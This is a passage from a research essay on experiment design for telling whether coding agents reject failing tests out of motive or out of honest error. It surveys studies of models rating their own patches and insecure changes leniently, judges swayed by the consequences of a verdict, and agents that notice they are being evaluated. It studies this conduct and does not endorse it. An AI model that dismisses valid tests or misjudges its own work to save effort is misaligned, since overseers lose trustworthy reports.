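| Altered tasks: conflict found | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Altered tasks: no conflict found | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Altered tasks: no conclusion | 0% | 34.9% |
| Original tasks: conflict found | 2.3% | 6.0% |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that their method misses nearly five times fewer conflicts. That is true if a miss means declaring that no conflict exists, but the improvement comes from cases where the method withholds a conclusion. It finds slightly fewer conflicts than plain judgement and raises more false alarms. Its advantage is that 51.1% of the altered tasks come with a proof, so a researcher can inspect the reasons instead of trusting a model.

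Altered tests are also more convenient than tests that programmers got wrong by accident. To find natural conflicts, the researchers searched GitHub for reports of incorrect tests from 2026, checked each candidate by hand and kept 22. *SpecGuard* found a conflict in nine and proved it in eight of those. It wrongly found no conflict in one case and reached no conclusion in the other twelve.

Eight of 22 is too few to build a set of naturally wrong tests from proofs alone. The certified cases would also be unrepresentative. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, the method worked best when the result depended only on explicit inputs or a short sequence of steps, and much less well when it depended on stored data or a complicated algorithm. An experiment limited to certified conflicts would therefore leave out many of the less clear-cut tests, where an agent has more room to reach whichever verdict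 is convenient.

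## Does the verdict change when the agent wrote the code?

If an agent's own code fails a valid test, the agent has made a mistake and still has work to do. Authorship variation checks whether this makes the agent more likely to reject the test. The researcher keeps the specification, test, code and result the same, and changes whether the code is, or appears to be, the agent's own. No published study appears to have varied authorship in this way and asked the agent whether the test is valid. The closest studies ask models to rate code or predict whether it will pass a test, so they offer only indirect evidence about when agents dismiss tests.

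### One patch in three conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for problems from SWE-bench, the larger set that SWE-bench Verified was drawn from. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common, and ran the projects' tests to find out which patches were correct. The models then rated the correctness of each patch on a ten-point scale without seeing the test results.

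| Condition | How the model meets the patch |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | The user presents it as a proposed patch, usually without saying who wrote it |
| Same turn | The model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply |
| Later turn | The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating |

A common summary of such ratings is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

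The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh conversation to 11% in the same turn and 8% in a later one. The study reports covering ten models, but these figures appear to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches rather than an average across models.

The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. This may be partly because correct patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. Either way, the agent was most lenient about its own code when that code would fail a valid test.

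The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study could barely tell right code from wrong. The wrong code they reviewed was work a model had submitted as finished, whereas the models in this study wrote each patch in a single attempt, so the faults were probably easier to see. We don't know how much authorship matters for subtler faults.

Khullar and colleagues found larger effects when they asked about risk. In one experiment, they added comments to the code in which its maintainers supposedly asked for insecure changes, and kept only the patches that made those changes. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after apparently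 leaking them. Reversals from low risk to high were a fifth to a tenth as common.

### Written by the model, or only shown as its own

The later-turn condition also works with a patch the model never wrote, because a researcher can insert any text as the model's earlier reply. Khullar and colleagues used this to have models rate one another's patches, both in a fresh conversation and as though the rater had written them. They measured how much each model's ratings rose above its own fresh-conversation ratings, so a model that tends to give high ratings would not distort the comparison.

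The rise was largest when the rater had written the patch itself, and often disappeared when another model had written it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 however the conversation presented them. So the format of the conversation can't fully explain the rise, at least for code correctness. In the computer-use experiments, though, models sometimes became more lenient about actions they had not chosen.

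Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in fresh conversations and told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point across these conditions. The models were rating harm, so the result might differ for correctness. Still, a researcher who only adds "you wrote this code" to a prompt could find no effect and wrongly conclude that authorship doesn't matter.

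A low rating in these experiments did not require the model to fix anything, so leniency saved it no obvious work and is weak evidence of a motive. The leniency could be a habit learned in training, where approving their own work may have been rewarded, or a tendency for models to stay consistent with what they have already written.

### Will this code pass this test?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study a case closer to failing tests. They gave twelve models a program and a unit test from LiveCodeBench and asked whether the program would pass. They had the true results for all 5,685 tests, which covered 177 problems. Each model judged its own programs and those of the other eleven.

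Their measure uses only tests that the program really failed:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own programs ÷ average rate of wrongly passing programs from unrelated models

The ratio is the rate at which a model wrongly passes its own failures divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 25. The ratio was 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, which was if anything slightly harsher on its own failures.

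GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, so its few failures may have been unusually hard to spot. To check, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three fairly strong models, using only tests that both had failed. The ratios fell to between 5 and 12. Difficulty may explain part of the original figure, but GPT-5 still favoured its own programs.

The models were predicting a test's result and had no reason to question the test. A coding agent that has run the test already knows the result, but the bias could still influence its verdict by making it overconfident in its code.

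### Better code and familiar code

A model might also rate its own code highly because the code is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, models that wrote better code were also better judges, with a correlation of 0.90. When the largest models preferred their own answers on the programming and general-knowledge tasks, they were right in 81% to 89% of cases.

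When a large model's own program was wrong and the other one was right, the model still chose its own in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. A coding agent could likewise be right to reject more tests of its own code, because that code is more often correct, but still be too slow to accept the tests that expose its mistakes. Comparing ratings of the same patch, as Khullar and colleagues did, removes the difference in code quality.

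Familiarity is another possible cause. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the judgements of older chat models with those of people. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

They suspected that models favour text with low perplexity, which is text that the model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, but other writing may too. For four of the six models they could examine, an answer's perplexity mattered and its author made little difference. They could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias.

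Familiarity explains less of the self-preference in the newer study of unit tests. Pombal and colleagues measured perplexity for nine open-weight models, and even among the most predictable quarter of programs the overall self-preference ratio was 1.48. It was 1.88 for programs that a model correctly identified as its own, and 0.72 for those of its own that it failed to identify. This fits the finding in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that self-preference grows with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a model may recognise its work by its style, so recognition and familiarity are hard to separate.

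Style alone can't explain why ratings of an identical patch rose in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. Style may have contributed indirectly, by making the model treat the earlier reply as really its own.

### Equally wrong answers from somebody else

A model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. It will then often choose a wrong answer, including its own, without favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. They measured

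excess self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the alternative each time. Across nine datasets, about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured disappeared. On MBPP+, the eleven models originally gave their own wrong programs an average 33% chance of being the better one. Only about 4 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction, although the remainder was statistically significant for seven models.

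Most of the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues' ratio also compares the judge's own failures with other models' failures, and their GPT-5 result suggests that some newer models may be more biased. But a ratio of 20 can come from a small difference in percentage points if the model almost never passes other models' programs by mistake.

Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference increased in some Qwen models. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure patches, and also found no consistent improvement.

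### Errors that models correct only for other people

An agent that can recognize a mistake may still fail to look for it in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected it in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

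The study defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, the blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

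Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct such errors. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. If so, the failure isn't due to convenience, since a model trained on few such corrections can leave an error alone even when it gains nothing by doing so.

Tsui's models had not written these errors, whereas in Khullar and colleagues' coding experiment the effect mostly required the model's own work. Another important difference is that Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. Tsui also notes that moving an error changes both its apparent author and its place in the conversation, and so limits the claim to conversational role.

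An agent with this blind spot might blame the test by default after a failure, without ever reconsidering its code. Asking the agent directly whether the test is valid could, like "Wait", make it look again. An experiment that asks this question may therefore underestimate how often agents blame tests in ordinary work.

### When the bug and the verdict have the same cause

An agent that misreads "double" as "add one" will write code that returns 3 for f(2), then reject the valid test that the code fails. The misreading produces both the bug and the verdict, so the agent would reject the test even if someone else had written the same code.

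Honest misreadings of a specification can look like an effect of authorship. Suppose a model misreads the specification in 30% of runs, and every misreading leads to faulty code and a rejected test. A researcher who studies only valid tests that fail because the code is faulty will select exactly those runs, so 100% of the agents that wrote the code reject the test. Fresh copies of the same model were not selected this way, and only 30% of them reject it. The gap of 70 percentage points comes entirely from selecting runs with honest errors.

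Tsui's results suggest that real mistakes are often of this kind. Besides planting errors, the study took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the mistakes they missed may have been beyond their knowledge, or the models may have repeated the same misjudgement. The blind spot was much larger for planted errors because models could usually correct those errors in a user's message.

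Using a different model as the newcomer helps only partly. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, so judges who agreed on a pass had made the same mistake. Judges from five model families agreed more than chance would predict, but only weakly (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so a second model would still catch some errors that the first one missed.

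A better control uses another author's code with the same fault. Roytburg and colleagues tried a version of this by repeating their analysis on cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. If the judge favored its own answer only because both models had misunderstood the problem in the same way, it should favor the other model's answer equally. The results were similar to the main ones, though less precise, so a shared misunderstanding probably does not explain all of the small preference that remained.

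The misreading can also persist in the coding agent's written reasoning. In Khullar and colleagues' same-turn condition, the model rated the patch right after working it out, and the AUROC was 0.89. In the later turn, the conversation contained the patch but not the hidden reasoning behind it, and the AUROC was still only 0.92. Carried-over reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though it may help explain why the same-turn figure was lower.

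### Agents that seemed to excuse their own company

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) shows that researchers can easily mistake something else for self-protection. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from raw materials to retail. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and agents that noticed a problem could name the step where they thought it had begun.

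When three companies shared the chain, agents based on GPT-4.1 Mini identified the right step in 13.4% of cases where the fault began in their own company and 44.3% of cases where it began in another. With six companies, the figures were 6.1% and 37.2%. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. The agents seemed reluctant to blame their own company.

But faults in an agent's own company also tend to begin closer to that agent. An agent at the faulty step finds the defect in its input and naturally blames an earlier step. Arslan therefore examined runs in which one company owned the whole chain, so no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault began. Splitting the chain among three companies hardly changed accuracy at the same positions, which went from 97.7% to 97.6%, from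 16.4% to 17.3%, and from 5.4% to 1.6%. The apparent self-protection disappeared when Arslan compared agents at the same position.

An agent that habitually blames the same step can produce such a gap without favouring its own company. When records were missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed step 1 in 95% of cases. Suppose six companies each run one step, faults are equally common at steps 1 to 5, and every agent from the faulty step onwards blames step 1. These agents would correctly locate 20% of the faults in their own company's step and 33% of the faults in other companies' steps.

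Coding agents could produce a similar artefact. An agent usually encounters failures in its own code late in a long conversation, and failures in inherited code near the beginning. The tests for its own code are also more likely to be new, including tests the agent wrote itself, which are often wrong. If a researcher only counts dismissals in ordinary transcripts, the effects of these differences will look like effects of authorship.

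### Asking the author and a newcomer

The missing experiment would ask the same model, in two separate conversations, how likely a failing test is to be valid. In the first, the model has just written the code that fails the test. In the second, which starts fresh, the user presents the same specification, code, test and failure report as somebody else's work. The researcher should use tests already known to be valid and include some wrong ones for comparison.

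Two more versions would use code with the same fault written by another model. One would present the code in a fresh conversation, and the other would insert it as the agent's own earlier work. The table shows, for each explanation, how often the agent would reject a valid test if that explanation alone were true.

| Explanation | Own code, original conversation | Own code, fresh conversation | Other model's code, shown as the agent's own | Other model's code, fresh conversation |
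|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the specification in every run | often | often | often | often |
| The author misread it in this run | often | rarely | rarely | rarely |
| The model trusts code in a familiar style | often | often | rarely | rarely |
| The model trusts whatever is in its own earlier replies | often | rarely | often | rarely |
| The model trusts code that it wrote and that the conversation shows as its own | often | rarely | rarely | rarely |

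Two of the explanations make the same predictions. The agent may have misread the specification in that run, or it may trust the code because it really did write it. The researcher can distinguish them by asking the agent what f(2) should be before it sees the test. If the agent answers 4 and then rejects a test for expecting 4, a misreading of that part of the specification can't be the reason. The question might prompt the agent to recheck its code, so it is safer to copy the conversation and ask for the expected value in one copy and the verdict in the other.

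The newcomer also needs the author's evidence. While writing the code, the author may have read files or run commands that give it a good reason to doubt the test. The researcher can give the newcomer those files and results but leave out the author's reasoning, which might pass on a misreading. The researcher can also add unrelated material to the newcomer's conversation to make it about as long as the author's, so that the failure comes equally late in both.

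The agent that wrote the code and the newcomer should each be responsible for repairing it if the test is valid. Otherwise only the author would save work by rejecting the test, and the effect of authorship couldn't be separated from the effect of saving work. If the author still rejected more valid tests than the newcomer, authorship would be affecting its verdict. Since both would save the same amount of work by rejecting a test, the reason might be misplaced confidence in its own code, which would be an honest error.

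## How can the variations be combined to separate motive from error?

Comparing an agent that wrote the code with a newcomer can show whether authorship affects the decision to reject a test, but not whether saving work does if both would save the same amount. To test the effect of saving work, the researcher has to change what the agent gains by rejecting the test and keep everything else the same. A combined experiment would vary this gain along with the test, its result and the author of the code. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for coding agents, but researchers have tried several of the steps on models that judge other models' work.

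### Four pairings of code and test

The researcher writes two versions of the doubling function f, a correct one that returns 4 for f(2) and a faulty one that returns 5, and runs each against both the valid test and the wrong one.

| | Valid test (expects 4) | Wrong test (expects 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code (returns 4) | pass | fail |
| Faulty code (returns 5) | fail | pass |

The valid test and the wrong test each pass once and fail once, and the agent can rerun either and get the same result because no logs are forged. But the code changes along with the result, since the valid test fails only on faulty code and the wrong test fails only on correct code. The agent might therefore be reacting to something it saw in the code rather than to the result.

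Averaging over the two tests removes some of this confusion. Suppose a failure adds F percentage points to the rate at which the agent calls a test wrong, and faulty code adds B. That rate is then F + B points higher when the valid test fails than when it passes. For the wrong test, the difference is F − B, so the average is F. The average equals F only if faulty code has the same effect on both verdicts. An agent that recognises the bug will probably trust the valid test more and the wrong test less, and the average would then understate F.

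Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar two-by-two design in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when models judge an action worth taking. They cross a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge, and a model that ignores the state of the room can't get them all right. Similarly, an agent that compares the test with the code but never consults the specification will be right in exactly two of the four pairings.

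The researcher should again include code that returns 3, so that the test can change while the code and the result don't.

### Changing what a dismissal gains

Payoff variation changes the consequences of the verdict, for example whether a dismissal ends the task. The researcher prepares a fixed list of further work and tells the agent which verdict will let it skip that work.

| Version | If the agent calls the test wrong | If the agent calls the test valid |
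|---|---|---|
| Dismissal pays | the task ends | the agent does the further work |
| Neither verdict pays | the agent does the further work | the agent does the further work |
| Acceptance pays | the agent does the further work | the task ends |

An agent that favours whatever ends the task should reject more tests in the first version than in the second, and fewer in the third. The third version matters because any mention of consequences might make an agent reject more tests, whichever verdict they favour.

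The researcher can also vary whether the test counts towards the agent's final score. If it doesn't count, dismissing a failure can't improve the score. Using both methods is safer because nobody knows in advance what a given model's training has taught it to pursue. The score may influence some agents even when the chance to finish early doesn't.

The agent should not be able to infer anything about the test from either payoff. It might suspect that a test doesn't count because somebody found a fault in it, so the researcher should say that the tests that count were chosen at random. Ending the task after a report of a flaw can also suggest that flaws are likely, as the exit in *ImpossibleBench* did, so every version should include the same warning that some tests are wrong.

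Two kinds of test, two kinds of code, two authors and three payoffs make a grid of 24 cells. Authorship is the hardest factor to control. Models seemed lenient mainly towards code they had really written, so the researcher can't label a prepared program as the agent's own. The agent has to write the code itself, and the runs that produce faulty code will include most of the runs in which it misread the specification.

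The researcher can compare payoffs fairly by waiting until the agent has written the code, then copying the conversation once for each payoff and announcing a different payoff in each copy. A misreading in the original conversation will be in every copy, so it can't explain why verdicts differ between them.

### What each explanation predicts

In the next table, only one explanation at a time influences the verdict. The columns for passing and failing tests are for ordinary working conditions, where a pass lets the agent finish and a failure means more work. The misreading is that f should double its input and add one, so f(2) would be 5.

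| Explanation | Valid test passes | Valid test fails | Wrong test passes | Wrong test fails | Failing test, agent's own code | Failing test, dismissal pays | No cell separates it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | valid | valid | wrong | wrong | no change | no change | motive, if every test is easy |
| Inability | guess | guess | guess | guess | no change | no change | deference, if it usually guesses "valid" |
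| Overconfidence in the code | valid | wrong | valid | wrong | more dismissals, if it trusts its own code most | no change | misreading, if it wrote the code; motive, if the payoff doesn't matter to it |
| Shared misreading | wrong | wrong | valid | valid | more false alarms, if it misread while writing | no change | overconfidence, if it wrote the code |
| Trained deference to tests | valid | valid | valid | valid | no change | no change | inability, if it usually guesses "valid" |
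| Motivated dismissal | valid | wrong | valid | wrong | no change, if the work saved is equal | more dismissals | overconfidence, if the payoff doesn't matter to it; correct judgement, if every test is easy |

Overconfidence and motivated dismissal produce the same verdicts in all four pairings, as they did in the thousand test runs. Only changing the payoff can distinguish them, and only if the agent responds to the change. An agent might have learned in training to blame failing tests because doing so earned reward, and it might keep blaming them when it gains nothing. The grid would classify this agent as overconfident. That is correct under the definition of motivated dismissal used here, because the agent's verdict no longer depends on the gain, even though the habit began because it was convenient.

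A researcher who supplies the code can easily tell a misreading from overconfidence, because an agent that thinks f(2) should be 5 will reject the valid test even when the code passes it. This comparison isn't possible if the misreading led the agent to write code that returns 5. The agent will then reject the valid test, which its code fails, and accept the wrong one, which its code passes, but so would an agent that merely trusted its own code.

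Agents often confirm their misreadings with tests of their own. Of the stages in *FeatureArc* where thorough tests passed on wrong code, 54.4% failed because of faulty logic or a misread specification. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, describes an agent based on Qwen 3.8 Max that, while writing mail software, reversed two arguments in a command to match a test it had written, although the official standard was among its files. The agent may have misread the standard or deferred to the test without rechecking the standard.

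Asking the agent in a copied conversation, as before, what f(2) should be can expose a misreading. It also helps separate deference from inability. If the agent answers 4 and then accepts a test that expects 5, it probably knew enough to object, so deference is more likely.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Hit and false alarm rates both rise when an agent becomes readier to call tests wrong, so neither rate alone measures judgement. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, combines them into two other measures. Sensitivity is how well the agent tells wrong tests from valid ones, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it calls a test wrong:

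sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that guesses has a sensitivity of 0. A positive criterion means the agent is reluctant to call tests wrong, and a negative one means it readily calls them wrong.

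The following figures are invented. They describe two agents that judge equal numbers of wrong and valid tests, all of them failing.

| Invented agent | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated, dismissal gains nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | +0.64 | 70% |
| Motivated, dismissal pays | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.29 | −0.39 | 72.5% |
| Weak but honest, either condition | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.33 | 57.5% |

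The motivated agent tells wrong tests from valid ones equally well in both conditions, but it needs much less evidence to reject a test when it benefits from doing so. It then rejects four times as many valid tests, yet its accuracy rises slightly because it also catches more of the wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the incentive had done no harm.

The weak agent is wrong more often than the motivated agent in both conditions. When dismissing a test brings no benefit, it rejects three times as many valid tests as the motivated agent does. But its verdicts don't depend on whether dismissal benefits it, so convenience doesn't explain its mistakes.

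Real models can also judge equally well and have opposite habits, as GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra did when reviewing code.

Sensitivity and criterion don't separate perfectly in language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 72 comparisons between prompts designed to make models more or less ready to give a certain answer. The prompts mainly moved the criterion, but sensitivity also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of the comparisons. A small change in sensitivity therefore shouldn't count against a motive. A large fall in sensitivity when dismissal is convenient would suggest that the agent had stopped reading the tests carefully, which convenience could also cause.

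The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, should stay the same throughout. In experiments on people, payoffs shift the criterion but not sensitivity, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing the temperature shifted both in language models.

The criterion can also reflect a bias toward a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so that "no" meant opposite things. Four of the models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they tended to answer "no". For failing tests, the researcher should ask whether the test is valid in half the trials and whether it is wrong in the other half, then combine the answers.

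z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so a perfect hit rate has no usable z value. The usual correction adds half a hit and one test to the counts before calculating the rate. If the agent catches all 20 wrong tests, the corrected rate is 20.5 ÷ 21, or about 98%. The result then depends heavily on the number of tests, so it is better to choose tests that the agent sometimes misjudges.

### Why the result has to stay the same

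An honest agent should also move its criterion when it learns something about the test. If the evidence follows the bell-curve model behind these formulas, the best criterion for an accurate agent moves by

change in criterion = −(change in the log-odds that the test is wrong) ÷ sensitivity

The invented agent's criterion moved by −1.03 with a sensitivity of about 1.28, which corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 in the log-odds that the test is wrong. An honest agent's criterion would move as far if evidence nearly quadrupled the odds of a wrong test.

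A failing result can be much stronger evidence than that. In the earlier thousand test runs, the odds that a test was wrong were about 41 times as high after a failure as after a pass. An honest agent with the same sensitivity should move its criterion by about −2.9 between passes and failures, almost three times as far as the motivated agent moved for the payoff. If the agent benefited from dismissing tests only when they failed, the researcher could not tell how much of the shift came from the payoff.

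Comparing how an agent treats the same failing test under two different payoffs separates motive from error, because the failure is equally informative in both versions. An honest agent therefore has no reason to change how much evidence it requires before dismissing the failure, however confident it is in its code.

The agent might still treat the question as a choice between actions. A person paid for every fault they report may sensibly report faults they doubt are real. The researcher should therefore tell the agent that the question is about whether the test is correct, and ask for a probability as well as a verdict. If the payoff changes the verdict but not the probability, it has probably affected what the agent is willing to report more than what it thinks. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) found a similar difference within models. Rewording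 a question could change a model's stated verdict while barely changing the judgement that the researchers read from its internal activity.

### Two experiments on models as judges

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, come closest to the analysis this experiment needs. They asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. They kept the recommendation and the reviews the same but gave increasingly detailed accounts of how another assistant had reached the recommendation. The longest account included a claim to have double-checked the requirement that a bad recommendation violated.

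When the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the longest one. They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations in both cases. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The sensitivity figures are rough because the hit rates are so close to 100%, but the rise in false alarms is clear. Two Claude models barely changed, so most of the rise came from the other three.

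Extra text shifted the models' criterion for rejecting a recommendation, even though they gained nothing by rejecting it. A shift is therefore evidence of motive only if the payoff caused it, but changing the payoff also changes the text, which could itself cause the shift.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the consequences of a verdict. Three models judged whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some versions of the prompt added that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining or permanent removal. Another added that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

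On two sets of safety questions, the added sentences lowered the share of responses judged unsafe by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the judge. The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight was from 33.1% to 23.3%, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. The same formulas apply if the judge's task is treated as detecting overtly harmful responses. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B's hit rate fell from 96% to 92% and its false alarm rate from 10% to 7.3% when it read that low scores meant removal. Its criterion therefore rose from −0.23 to +0.02, and its sensitivity fell from 3.03 to 2.86. With 150 responses of each kind, changes this small could be due to chance.

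The pattern across the whole study is harder to attribute to chance, although Gupta and colleagues' statistical test treats 72 overlapping comparisons as independent and counts no change as leniency. The cause is less clear. They expected the promise of release to make the judges stricter, but it also made them more lenient. The plain prompt had no extra sentence, so the judges may have been responding to any announcement of an important safety evaluation. The consequences also fell on another model, so a judge gained nothing for itself. To avoid the same uncertainty, a study of coding agents would need one variation that reverses the consequence and another that adds a neutral sentence.

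### A neutral change of wording

A placebo is a change to the prompt that should make no difference. In a test that varies the payoff, it could be a sentence of the same length saying that the company stores its test reports by month. The researcher should also word each payoff in several ways, because the wording might matter more than the payoff.

*Compared to What?* (2026) shows the need for this control. It repeated an experiment that had found five significant effects of patients' demographic details on a model's medical answers. In four of the five cases, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also had a significant effect. The apparent bias may have been a general sensitivity to wording.

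The size of the numbers in a reward can change a model's behavior even when the incentives stay the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 0.636, in opposite directions for different models. A researcher who awards points for a dismissal could therefore multiply every point value by 100 as a placebo, since this leaves the incentives unchanged.

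Placebos have little effect on some judges and a large effect on others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that a neutral note changed about 1 in 100 of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts beyond chance, while an appeal to authority changed 32 in 100. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels considerably shifted the choices of most of the small models tested. Researchers therefore have to measure the placebo's effect on each agent.

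A note's content probably matters more than its presence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a note that named a source but made no claim affected judges about as much as a placebo of the same length. A confident claim that the work had a particular fault affected them far more. Payoff sentences should therefore never suggest what is wrong with the test.

### A verdict before the result

Asking the agent for a verdict on the test before it sees the result shows how it judges the test without knowing about the failure. This verdict has to come from a copy of the conversation that never contained the result, because telling the agent to ignore a result it has seen isn't enough. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such instructions did not bring models closer to the decisions they made without the information,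 and sometimes took them further away.

An early verdict can still be wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write many solutions to small Python problems. After each batch, a program kept the highest-scoring solutions as examples for the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

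| Problem | Judge reads the solution directly | Judge commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

Each cell gives the counts from two runs. Early commitment eliminated bad solutions to the first problem but produced more of them for the second, where the judge's own solution was wrong. That solution accepted badly formed durations, and the program then favoured solutions with the same fault. In one run, the final solutions were exactly as accurate on the hidden tests as the judge's own.

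The success on the first problem may have been partly luck. Claude Opus 4.8 solved it in only one of three separate attempts, so in another run it might have committed to a wrong answer there too. The study is small, with four problems and one family of judges, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses such judges. But the mechanism is simple and would apply to tests. An agent that thinks f(2) should be 5 will call the valid test wrong before it sees any result, and committing to that verdict preserves the mistake.

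The specification therefore has to remain the standard of correctness, but the agent's verdict before it sees the result is useful for comparison. If the agent rejects a valid test both before and after seeing the result, the failure did not cause its objection. If it changes its mind after a failure, it may have learned something from it, so the researcher still has to check whether it changes its mind more often when dismissing the test is convenient.

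*Self-Blinding* reports that models came much closer to their uninformed decisions when they could see those decisions, although some models occasionally overrode them. A researcher could also show an agent its own early verdict that a test is valid, then reveal the failure. An honest agent might reconsider, but it should do so equally often under every payoff. This should be a separate condition, because an agent might keep its early verdict to appear consistent, which would hide the effect of a payoff.

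### Checking what the agent noticed

If changing the payoffs doesn't change the agent's verdict, the agent may have overlooked them. To check, the researcher can copy the conversation after the verdict and ask the agent in that copy what would have happened if it had judged the test to be wrong. Asking before the verdict would draw attention to the payoff. If the agent answers incorrectly, the unchanged verdict is little evidence about its motive.

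Reading the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for these tests. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning for words about consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements, even though a sentence about consequences had shifted its verdicts. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but the result shows that the absence of such words doesn't mean the model overlooked the sentence.

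An agent may also notice that it is in an experiment. A program with one trivial function and an elaborate set of rewards looks artificial, and an agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave unusually well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this awareness by recording when models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested, and by asking them to tell evaluations from real use.

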